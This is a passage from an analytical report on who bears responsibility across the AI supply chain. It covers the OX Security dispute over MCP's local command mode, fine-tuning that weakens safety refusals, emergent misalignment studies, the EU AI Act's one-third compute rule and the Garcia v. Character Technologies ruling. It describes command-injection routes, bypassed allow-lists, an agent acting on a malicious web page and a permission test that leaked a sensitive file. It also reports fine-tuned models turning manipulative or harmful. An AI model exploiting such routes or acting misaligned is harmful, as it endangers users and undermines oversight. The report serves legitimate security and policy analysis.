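Much of the reporting relies on OX for most of the detailed position it attributes to Anthropic. According to VentureBeat, the only word Anthropic explicitly put on the record was "expected". OX says Anthropic also regarded the local mode as a secure default and considered developers responsible for checking input. Anthropic did not answer VentureBeat's request for comment.

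ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes a longer statement in which Anthropic told OX, "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability". Anthropic's reason was that the user must explicitly approve the change to the file. This makes some sense for a coding assistant, where the person approving the change owns the computer, but not for a public web service, where the person entering the configuration may be the attacker.

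The Model Context Protocol project's own security policy confirms part of OX's account. It warns that the local mode "is not a sandbox", meaning that it does not confine the programs it starts. Anyone who runs a local tool with reduced privileges has to enforce the separation themselves. According to the policy, the kit cannot protect an application from a malicious tool, because the tool can run any code once the application has started it. That is true, but OX's main complaint is that strangers can choose which program starts.

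### The case that this is intended behaviour

The best defence of the design is *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"* (Hirschberg, 2026), by the chief technology officer of ARMO, another security company. Hirschberg accepts that the flaws OX found in individual products are real, but points out that many ordinary programming tools also read a command from a file and run it. Jupyter, which scientists use to run code in notebooks, has done so for about a decade, and nobody calls that a critical flaw.

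Hirschberg argues that the vulnerability arises where untrusted input reaches the command. Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, is designed to run scripts that it finds in a certain folder. In 2024 researchers found that a malicious project could place a script in that folder. The vulnerability was that outsiders could write to the folder, and Git still runs scripts from it. By the same reasoning, a web application that lets strangers fill in MCP's command field has a flaw, but the field is working properly.

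A filter in the official kits might not help much either. A software developer commenting on the Tom's Hardware article argued that altering commands could break legitimate tools, and that an attacker who controls both the command and the program it starts could move the harmful code into the program. OX's results support this objection. The products Flowise and Upsonic already allowed only certain commands, but OX got past both restrictions because some permitted commands can start other programs. OX still proposes a list of permitted commands as one remedy for the official kits.

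Hirschberg also points out that the designers of older tools assumed a person would read a configuration file before the computer acted on it, but an AI agent can now write the file itself after reading a malicious web page. Hirschberg is right that this is a problem for the whole software industry. However, MCP's designers had less excuse than Jupyter's for assuming that a person would always be checking, because MCP exists to connect AI models to tools.

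### Who could fix it, and who knows which input is untrusted

A change to the official kits would protect only products that adopted the new version, so OX exaggerates when it claims that one change would "instantly" protect every product built on them. But OX's proposal would still take less work overall. The maintainers would have to change a handful of kits, whereas otherwise thousands of application builders would each have to discover the same danger and write their own protection. OX argues that most of these builders are not security engineers, and its advisory lists five related flaws that other researchers had reported one at a time in 2025 and 2026.

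The application builder knows where input comes from, because it decided who can edit the configuration. The kit receives only a line of text and can't determine whether it came from the builder's own file or a stranger's browser. This is a good reason to make the builder responsible for checking input, and it means that no automatic filter in the kit could replace that check.

One proposal in OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* is that developers either list the permitted commands in advance or set an option stating that the application may run arbitrary ones. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads the research team, told TechTalks that the kit could block arbitrary commands by default and that the option's name could warn developers not to expose it to user input. The kit would not have to determine which input was untrusted, because the developer, who knows, would have to decide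 what to allow before the application could run.

This would require every existing developer to make a small change, and some would switch the option on without thinking. It would not stop a malicious tool from a public directory. But the local mode could still start any program, so the objection that a filter would break it does not apply. VentureBeat also offers the defence that a universal standard should not dictate what applications may run, but the standard already dictates some of what applications must do, which weakens that defence. For example, Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, proposed that any application offering one-click installation of local tools must show the user the exact command and get explicit consent. The maintainers have adopted that rule as final.

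On balance, the application builder is responsible for letting a stranger reach the command field, and Anthropic was right not to promise that a filter would prevent it. Anthropic's refusal to add a warning option is harder to defend, because it would have taken little work and would have alerted builders to a danger that many of them had evidently missed.

### A design without a number

Even the flaw that vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix had an entry in the public catalogue, so users could find out about it. Twelve products in OX's advisory also have entries, but the design they share does not. A company can therefore update LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to different models, and pass its security scan. If it then installs another product with the same unguarded command field, it may get no warning until someone reports that product's flaw separately.

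Some known flaws have no CVE number, including one in LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows. OX found more than 915 copies of LangFlow open to the internet. OX reported the flaw on 11 January 2026 and says the maintainers did not directly acknowledge it until 18 March.

Without a shared entry, each maker also decides for itself whether it has a flaw. OX names 13 projects, including software from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, whose makers or maintainers dismissed its reports as expected behaviour. Some replied that their systems are supposed to let users run code. Others described their software as a connecting layer and held the developers who use it responsible. Others said that the code runs in an isolated environment. OX accepts that isolation can protect other users' data, but says an attacker could still steal computing power. The isolation defence seems sound within that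 limit, but every supplier between Anthropic and the finished application could use the connecting-layer defence.

Other makers have given similar answers about separate MCP problems. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* quotes Microsoft saying that one of its tools was "working as designed". The team behind Archon OS replied that its product was "meant to just be a local app right now". That position is reasonable until somebody puts the product on a public server, and the team may not know when that happens.

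Giving the whole design a vulnerability number would mark every application that uses the local mode as vulnerable, including one where the pharmacy's builder wrote a fixed command. Security teams might learn to ignore the alert. An explicit option for arbitrary commands would be more useful to them, since they could search their code for it.

### What has changed since

The maintainers first responded by changing their guidance. Nine days after OX contacted Anthropic in January 2026, they added a warning to the project's security policy to use stdio adapters with caution, according to VentureBeat. OX's researchers said the change "didn't fix anything". It did alert developers who read the policy to the risk. By 1 May the maintainers had added none of the restrictions OX recommended.

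Several products did change, as OX's advisory and VentureBeat's survey of fixes show:

| Product | Has a CVE number | Response |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Yes | Fixed in a new version |
| DocsGPT | Yes | Fixed on its own website |
| LettaAI | No | Fixed on its own website |
| Upsonic | Yes | Added a warning for developers |
| LangFlow | No | OX lists all versions as affected |
| Windsurf | Yes | No confirmed fix by 1 May 2026 |
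| Langchain-Chatchat | Yes | No confirmed fix by 1 May 2026 |

Fixing a product's online service doesn't necessarily help people who installed the software themselves. For example, OX's advisory lists every version of LettaAI as affected, even though LettaAI's online service was fixed.

A large revision of MCP followed on 28 July 2026. It tightened login requirements and made it easier to run tools over the internet at scale, but it does not restrict what the local mode can start, and it may give application builders more to do. Kale, who builds agent systems, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines they run. The internet company Akamai reached a similar conclusion before the release, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security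 challenges for developers* (2026). Akamai credited the revision with removing some older risks, but warned that applications would have to guard against tampering with information that the new design leaves in users' hands.

The maintainers have also organised their security work better. When someone reports a flaw in one official kit, its maintainers now check whether the others share it and try to release the fixes together. A Model Context Protocol interest group on security, which anyone can join, covers how to isolate local tools, how applications can verify what they start, and default settings across the kits. The group could take up OX's proposal, but it has to pass validated work to the groups that own each part of the standard.

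Disputes about approval have continued. Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, reports a test in which OX gave Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, permanent permission to let a tool read a harmless file. The tool then obtained a sensitive file without another prompt. According to OX, Anthropic replied that this is the documented effect of permanent permission. A narrower permission would be safer. Hirschberg recommends the approach of direnv, a programming tool that asks for approval again whenever its configuration file changes.

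Builders are still fixing other MCP problems one product at a time. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports a researcher's account of server-side request forgery, the technique used against Capital One in 2019. Google, JPMorgan, the software company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city had each fixed the flaw in their own MCP servers, according to the researcher.

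## Fine-tuners: lost safety training and the EU's one-third rule

Connecting a model to a drug database doesn't change the model, but fine-tuning changes its weights and may change what it refuses to do. The pharmacy's fine-tuner trained the model on transcripts of pharmacists' conversations, presumably to make it answer more like a pharmacist. That training may also have made the model more willing to help with dangerous requests, although nobody intended this and the transcripts contained no examples of such help.

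### Why new training can weaken old training

A fine-tuning example usually has three parts: the standing instructions, a user's question and the answer the fine-tuner wants. The training program measures how probable the model finds that answer, then adjusts the weights to make it more probable. Mathematically, it looks for the change in the weights that minimises the sum, over all the examples, of

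−log p(answer | instructions, question)

where p is the probability the model gives the wanted answer. A short answer with a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the sum, while one with a probability of 50% adds only 0.7.

The sum covers only the fine-tuner's own examples. If none of them contains a dangerous request, the sum does not measure whether the model still refuses such requests, and an adjustment that makes pharmacy answers more probable may weaken those refusals.

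Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that models can lose safety training when fine-tuned on ordinary data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service and Llama-2-7b-Chat using Meta's released weights. Two of the ordinary datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and the third, LLaVA-Instruct, teaches a model to discuss pictures.

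Before and after the training, the researchers gave each model 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 categories of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of replies that got a 5.

| Model | Harmless dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
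| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

In the first row, the number of fully harmful replies rose from about 18 to 105 after a single pass through the data. For Llama, the researchers used the officially recommended settings. Deliberately harmful data did much more damage, but the harmless data matters more for an honest fine-tuner, who would have no reason to suspect it.

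Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget some of its earlier training as it learns something new. Or helpfulness and caution may conflict, so that training only on helpful answers makes the model more helpful but less cautious.

Both models are obsolete, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones. The study also measured whether models comply with prohibited requests, not whether they give worse advice about warfarin. Still, it gives the pharmacy reason to doubt that a model the developer tested thoroughly is still safe after someone else has trained it. Refusals weakened unevenly, with fraud and political campaigning among the worst-affected categories, so a fine-tuner that tests refusals on only one or two topics could miss the problem.

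### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes and found that the models then gave harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas. This differs from a loss of refusals because the model may still refuse a directly harmful request, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which summarises this research.

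Later work produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared in three families of open models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, even when the training changed only a tiny add-on to the model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports how often it occurred in three such models when each was asked 168 questions outside its training topic, eight times per question. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the one trained on sports advice 27.3%, and the one trained on financial advice 34.5%.

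These rates depend heavily on the questions and the scoring. A common method uses eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues and has another model rate each answer from 0 to 100, once for coherence and once for alignment. *Position* (2026), which argues that this field needs stronger evidence, counts an answer as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. The researchers fine-tuned models on two harmless datasets, one about aesthetic preferences and one about scatological ones, and collected 1,200 answers from each model. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on the aesthetic dataset and 4.5% after training on the scatological one. An earlier study had found 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code.

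Harmless data may therefore cause some emergent misalignment. But the judge may also be giving low scores to answers that are merely odd, in which case some of the low rates in other studies are weak evidence of misalignment. Rates of around 30% would be harder to explain this way.

Other researchers have found the effect less often. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, each with more than 200 billion parameters (weights). This is hard to reconcile with reports of the effect in smaller models, though differences in training data and in how studies define "consistent" may explain part of the gap. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found that it was sensitive to minor features of the data. At first, a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but the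 researchers found that this was largely due to the length of the answers. Once they evened out the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

A single overall rate can also hide what has changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates often behaved badly in very different ways. They add that the usual tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment. A pharmacy would want to know whether its chatbot had become manipulative or only less competent, because the two problems need different fixes.

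A leading explanation is that the model learns unpleasant characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning brings them out. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched four open models for patterns of internal activity linked to such characters. Training on misaligned data strengthened patterns linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those linked to safety and to being an assistant. Adjusting individual patterns directly made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

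If this is right, the developer and the fine-tuner both contribute to the result, because the developer supplied the characters and the fine-tuner brought them out. But the fine-tuner is the one that can notice the result, because it has the changed model, while the developer may not know that model exists.

For the pharmacy's fine-tuner, loss of refusals is probably a bigger risk than emergent misalignment. The pharmacy's transcripts are mostly good advice, with perhaps a few mistakes, while the experiments with the highest rates of emergent misalignment used datasets made up of bad advice.

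### Making safety training survive

The most obvious remedy is to add examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues tried this with Alpaca and GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 250 added examples, the share of fully harmful replies fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. It was 19.7% with 500 examples, but rose to 22.1% with 1,000. All three rates are well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

More recent results are more encouraging, at least for emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually learn the task before they become misaligned, so stopping the training early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of the models' performance on the task. Customers of a paid service often cannot inspect the model partway through, but making smaller adjustments at each training step removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. These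 precautions take little effort, so a fine-tuner that skipped them and did not test the result would have little excuse.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects evidence that such measures are not a complete solution. Early stopping removed the problem in one model but only suppressed it in another. Three measures that companies might use in practice reduced misalignment, but some of what remained appeared only in response to particular prompts, including harmless ones. A fine-tuner could therefore release a model that scores well on a standard test but still misbehaves when a customer happens to send one of those prompts.

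Developers may not be able to prevent this in advance either. The same paper cites an experiment with four models, each originally trained on a different selection of data. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had behaved best beforehand. The developer can still make its model as robust as possible, but someone has to retest it after each round of fine-tuning.

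### Paid tuning services and downloaded weights

Who can do that testing depends on how the fine-tuner gets the model. With a paid service, the customer uploads its examples and the developer trains the model on its own machines. The customer can use the fine-tuned model but never receives the weights. When Qi and colleagues tested OpenAI's service in 2023, the only training setting they could control was the number of passes through the data.

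| What the developer can do | Paid tuning service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the training data | Yes | No |
| Add its own safety examples | Yes | Only by publishing them |
| Test the changed model | Yes | Only if someone provides it |
| Withdraw a dangerous version | Yes | No |
| Forbid certain uses | Yes, and it can cut off access | In the licence, with little means of checking |

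OpenAI was already screening customers' data in 2023. Screening can expose confidential material to the developer, such as the health information in pharmacists' conversations. It was also unreliable at the time. Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful examples through three standard moderation tools, none of which flagged more than 27% of the answers. GPT-4 flagged every example, so better screening was possible.

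But even perfect screening would have let the Alpaca data through, because there is nothing wrong with it. Testing the finished model is therefore more useful than inspecting the data. A developer that sells fine-tuning should have to run the same refusal tests before and after training and show the customer both results. It already has the tests, is paid for the service, and controls whether anyone can use the changed model. This requirement would make the accountability for fine-tuning that CoSAI's framework assigns to the developer more concrete. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also recommends that fine-tuning services give customers access to intermediate versions of the model and tools for monitoring alignment.

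The developer's test would not be enough for the pharmacy. It would show whether the model still refuses to help with fraud, but probably not whether it still asks about other medicines. The fine-tuner has to write a test for that, because it knows what the model is for.

Once a fine-tuner has downloaded the weights, the developer has little control beyond its terms, which may not mention safety, as with Kimi K2. Meta published a list of prohibited uses for Llama 2, but its guide also encouraged people to fine-tune the model for their own products. That advice is reasonable as long as it comes with a warning that the model may stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. A developer could also publish its refusal tests and the original model's scores so that every fine-tuner can compare its own results against them.

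Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a similar division. The developer would test the original model on general benchmarks, and whoever modifies it would test the result in its intended setting. They also recommend keeping a copy of the original. If the pharmacy's chatbot approved ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin, someone could put the same question to that copy. A safe answer would suggest that the error came from the fine-tuning or from something the application builder had added. If the copy also approved the ibuprofen, the fault was probably there from the start, though the fine-tuner should still have caught it.

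### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the firm that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

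Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

For many large language models, the number of arithmetic operations in training is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Suppose the developer trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and the pharmacy's fine-tuner then trained it on 100 million tokens of transcripts.

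| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold | One third of the original | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 70 billion × 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The fine-tuning would have to be 50,000 times as large to reach the threshold. The number of parameters is the same in every row, so applying the rule only requires comparing amounts of text, and the fine-tuner would need 5 trillion tokens. If a conversation with a pharmacist is 1,000 tokens long, the fine-tuner has 100,000 conversations and would need 5 billion.

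A fine-tuner that doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original model took uses a fixed threshold instead. For most models this is a third of 10²³ operations, almost 800 times what the pharmacy's fine-tuner used. For models with systemic risk it is a third of 10²⁵. The Commission's draft guidelines had set a much lower threshold of about 3 × 10²¹, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The pharmacy's fine-tuner used only about a seventieth of that.

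The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models alike, because training a larger model on the same text takes more computation. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

### For and against the one-third rule

A start-up can quickly work out whether it counts as a provider under the rule, without hiring a lawyer or a testing laboratory. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". This argument is serious because, if every fine-tune made its author a provider, a two-person firm that trained a model to write in the style of its newsletter would have to produce technical documentation for the authorities.

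The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much safety is lost. One pass through a small public dataset raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 5.5% to 31.8%. Meanwhile, a firm could use trillions of tokens to teach a model Finnish, cross the threshold and leave the model's refusals intact. The Commission has some reason to want documentation from that firm, which has used a great deal of new data and may have infringed copyright. But the smaller fine-tune is the greater concern for the model's behaviour.

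But lowering the threshold would help less than it seems. A fine-tuner that becomes a provider has duties only for its own changes. For most models, it must document the changes, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. The documentation has to cover testing and its results, which might prompt some firms to test, but they do not have to reach any particular score. Duties to evaluate a model and reduce its risks apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the 70-billion-parameter model is below that threshold.

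For models that do carry systemic risk, the Commission argues that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the risk. This suggests, though the guidelines do not say so, that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. If so, the developer ought to find out how ordinary fine-tuning affects the model's safeguards before releasing the weights.

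Hacker and Holweg, writing about the draft, would keep the computation threshold and add a second test. The modifier would carry out a "consequence scan", a short structured review of what could go wrong, and would become a provider if the scan revealed a major risk. Well-curated industrial data would normally pass, while a collection of hate speech would not. They point out that someone could otherwise use little computation to turn an advanced model into a hate bot without taking on any of a provider's duties.

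Their proposal would catch that case, as well as changes that involve no training, such as a dangerous system prompt. I doubt it would catch the more common case. A reviewer who scanned Alpaca for likely consequences would find recipes and homework help and conclude there was nothing to worry about. A short test of refusals before and after fine-tuning would find the problem. Anyone who offers a fine-tuned model to the public could be required to run this test without becoming a provider. It would cost a small firm some money, but far less than full documentation, particularly if the developer had already published the test questions.

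The Commission may still change the rule. It has promised to review the guidelines as technology develops, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of computation thresholds among the Commission's plans for the year, without specifying which thresholds. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes newer guidance in which a modifier's duties may depend on its control over the resulting system as well as on the size of the change. The Commission does not appear to have revised the one-third figure since.

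When a customer fine-tunes a model through a paid service, it may be unclear whether the customer or the developer is the modifier. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that an important factor may be who controls the weights, which would normally make the developer the modifier. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), considers it unclear in some cases whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply, and recommends settling this by contract. A fine-tuner who downloads the weights may have nobody to negotiate with, since the choice is to accept a standard licence or do without the model.

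The guidelines interpret only the AI Act and don't address liability, so the pharmacy's fine-tuner could use 50,000 times less compute than the threshold and still have to explain to a court why it never checked whether its model had stopped warning people about warfarin.

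## Model suppliers and application makers: Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot app in federal court in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, alleging that it had supplied technology used in the app. The judge therefore had to consider whether a supplier can be liable for an AI application that another company built and offered to the public.

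### Character.AI and its ties to Google

The facts in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, come from Garcia's complaint. Judge Anne Conway had to assume they were true when she ruled in May 2025, and no trial later tested them.

Character.AI lets people message chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or characters that users design. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023. According to the complaint, he became dependent on it within a few months, grew withdrawn and left his school basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app and thought social media was the cause. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after he last messaged a character he had become attached to.

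The app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a conversational model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. The founders left that November to start Character Technologies and launched their app about a year later.

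In May 2023 Google began supplying the new company with cloud services, including specialised processors, in return for a note that it could convert into shares. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed some of Character's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. Sewell had died about five months earlier, so the deal cannot have contributed to his death, and Garcia's case against Google depended on the earlier ties.

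### Whether an app is a product

Strict liability would have spared Garcia from proving that anyone had been careless, but in US law it applies only to products. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. (The EU's new product liability rules avoid this argument by expressly covering software.)

American courts rarely treat words or ideas as products. They have rejected product liability claims over a violent video game and over the rulebooks of Dungeons & Dragons. But they disagree about online platforms. A Florida court had already held that Lyft's app was a product, in a case where a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed the app had distracted the driver.

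Conway found that some of Garcia's allegations were about what the characters said and others were about the app's design. Garcia alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

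On this reasoning, a patient harmed by the pharmacy's chatbot should complain that the chatbot never asks what other medicines a customer takes, because that is a design choice. A complaint that it gave a wrong answer about ibuprofen looks more like a complaint about information.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point about the mannerisms, since a character's stutter is both a design choice and part of what the character expresses. He is less convincing about the missing age check, which a court can assess without reading any conversation. Goldman argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevents the government from requiring age checks online, so an app without them cannot be defective. That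 argument weakened a month after Conway's ruling, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, although that case did not concern chatbots.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes recent cases in which other courts asked whether an individual feature works like a traditional component or safety mechanism, without deciding whether software in general is a product. The guide adds that such cases can be expensive even for defendants who win, because they may first have to hand over internal test results and risk assessments. Juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

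Garcia's negligence claim did not depend on whether the app was a product. Conway was not persuaded that Character owed the kind of special duty a hospital owes a patient in its custody. But she held that the defendants, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. An application builder could therefore owe a duty of care even if a court regards its chatbot as a service.

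### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because Character.AI's users have a right to receive speech. Conway let them assert that right on the users' behalf, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law that discriminated against its young male customers.

However, Conway said the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the app to video games and social media, which have some First Amendment protection, but had not shown that it was similar in the ways that mattered. For Conway, the question was whether the output was expressive. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and lets the model decide which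 posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output raised a similar doubt, and declined to hold that it was speech "at this stage".

Goldman considers this plainly wrong because speech is stringing words together, and he thinks the only real question is who is speaking. He also notes that Barrett was writing only for herself, so her opinion is not law. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls the judge's analysis "cursory".

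Goldman is probably right that the chatbot's words are speech, but accepting that would not have ended the case. A pharmacist who carelessly tells a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen is speaking, and the patient can still sue. A court that treated a chatbot's output as speech would still have to decide how much protection it deserves and whether a claim about a missing age check restricts speech at all.

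### The rule for makers of parts

Google argued that it could not be liable because it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia replied that Google was a component manufacturer. American courts often take the rule for component manufacturers from section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, which courts can choose to adopt. It makes the maker of a part liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

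- The part itself was defective, and that defect caused the harm.
- The maker substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

If neither applies, the maker of a sound part is not liable just because someone else used it badly. The Restatement's commentary justifies this on practical grounds, since liability would require the maker to examine a product it had no role in developing and become expert enough to review the decisions of the firm already responsible for it.

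Conway first narrowed the claim, reasoning that Google had not supplied a part if Character had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. This distinction would help a company that publishes a research paper, but probably not one that releases a model's weights, because the weights themselves go into the finished product.

But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, that the model underneath it "was invented and initially built at Google", and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. Conway held that such close involvement, if proved, could amount to substantial participation in integrating Google's models into the app. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to give its words too much meaning.

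The processors are the weakest part of this reasoning. Conway herself cited a case in which a company had designed car seats with the car maker Saturn, and the court found that this was not substantial participation in integrating the seats into the cars. Renting processors to a chatbot company seems to involve even less influence over the product. The claim that Google engineers had built the underlying model was much more relevant, and Garcia would have needed evidence for it.

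Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character's wrongdoing. That claim required that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. She thought Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that it knew Character was distributing a defective product. She also distinguished Google's cloud services, which were tailored to Character's needs, from services open to everyone. A model host that sells every customer the same access would be much harder to sue on this basis.

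Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. It told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025), that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". According to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*, Google also said it had a licence to Character's technology but no ownership stake.

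Goldman fears that the ruling could make any developer strictly liable for whatever other firms build with its model. Developers might then stop selling access and offer only their own applications, which would concentrate the industry further. He acknowledges that he doesn't know product liability law well enough to say how new the reasoning is. The ruling does not go as far as he fears, since Conway relied on an unusual history between the two companies. But a later court that relied heavily on her remarks about processors could extend liability to ordinary suppliers.

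Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, under which any one defendant can be made to pay the whole award. If Garcia had won against both companies and a jury had assigned Google 20% of the fault, Google would have owed 20% of the damages.

### What the ruling left undecided

On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides whether the plaintiff would have a valid claim if everything in the complaint were true. Conway dismissed one claim, for intentionally causing emotional distress, and let the others continue. She did not decide whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death or whether Google helped to build it. Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, said that the court "did not pick winners or losers". Law360 was less careful, reporting that the court had found "sufficient evidence" of Google's contribution when it had considered only allegations.

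The two sides would next have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. Google could then have asked for judgment without a trial and shown, for example, that it or Character had fixed the problems its employees raised in 2021. Goldman thought such evidence might defeat the claim that Google knew of a defect. An appeals court might also have disagreed with Conway, but defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal at this stage. Her ruling, like any trial judge's, does not bind other judges.

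The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. The agreement covered Character, its founders and Google, who also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. They did not disclose the terms or admit liability. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case, JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. In late February the settlement was still pending, and an Orlando law firm was claiming a share of the fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

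A settlement left the supplier's liability undecided, as with Amazon after the Capital One breach. The lawsuits may still have affected the product. In October 2025, while they were under way, Character announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats and introduce age checks.

### Warnings about parts that others add

Garcia's claim against Google concerned a part that allegedly made another company's product dangerous. The US Supreme Court considered the reverse in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), where others had added the dangerous parts. The defendants had sold pumps, turbines and other equipment to the Navy, mostly without asbestos. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or parts to work as intended, and the Navy added them later. Two sailors developed cancer, and their families sued the equipment makers for failing to warn of the danger.

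The makers argued that they were not responsible for parts they had not supplied. The Court rejected this by six votes to three. It also rejected a broader rule that would have required a warning whenever a maker could foresee that someone might add a dangerous part. It held that a maker must warn if three conditions are met:

1. Its product requires the added part.
2. It knows, or has reason to know, that the combined product is likely to be dangerous in its intended use.
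3. It has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

A product "requires" a part if the maker directs customers to add it, if the product would be useless without it, or if the maker installs such a part knowing it will need to be replaced with a similar one.

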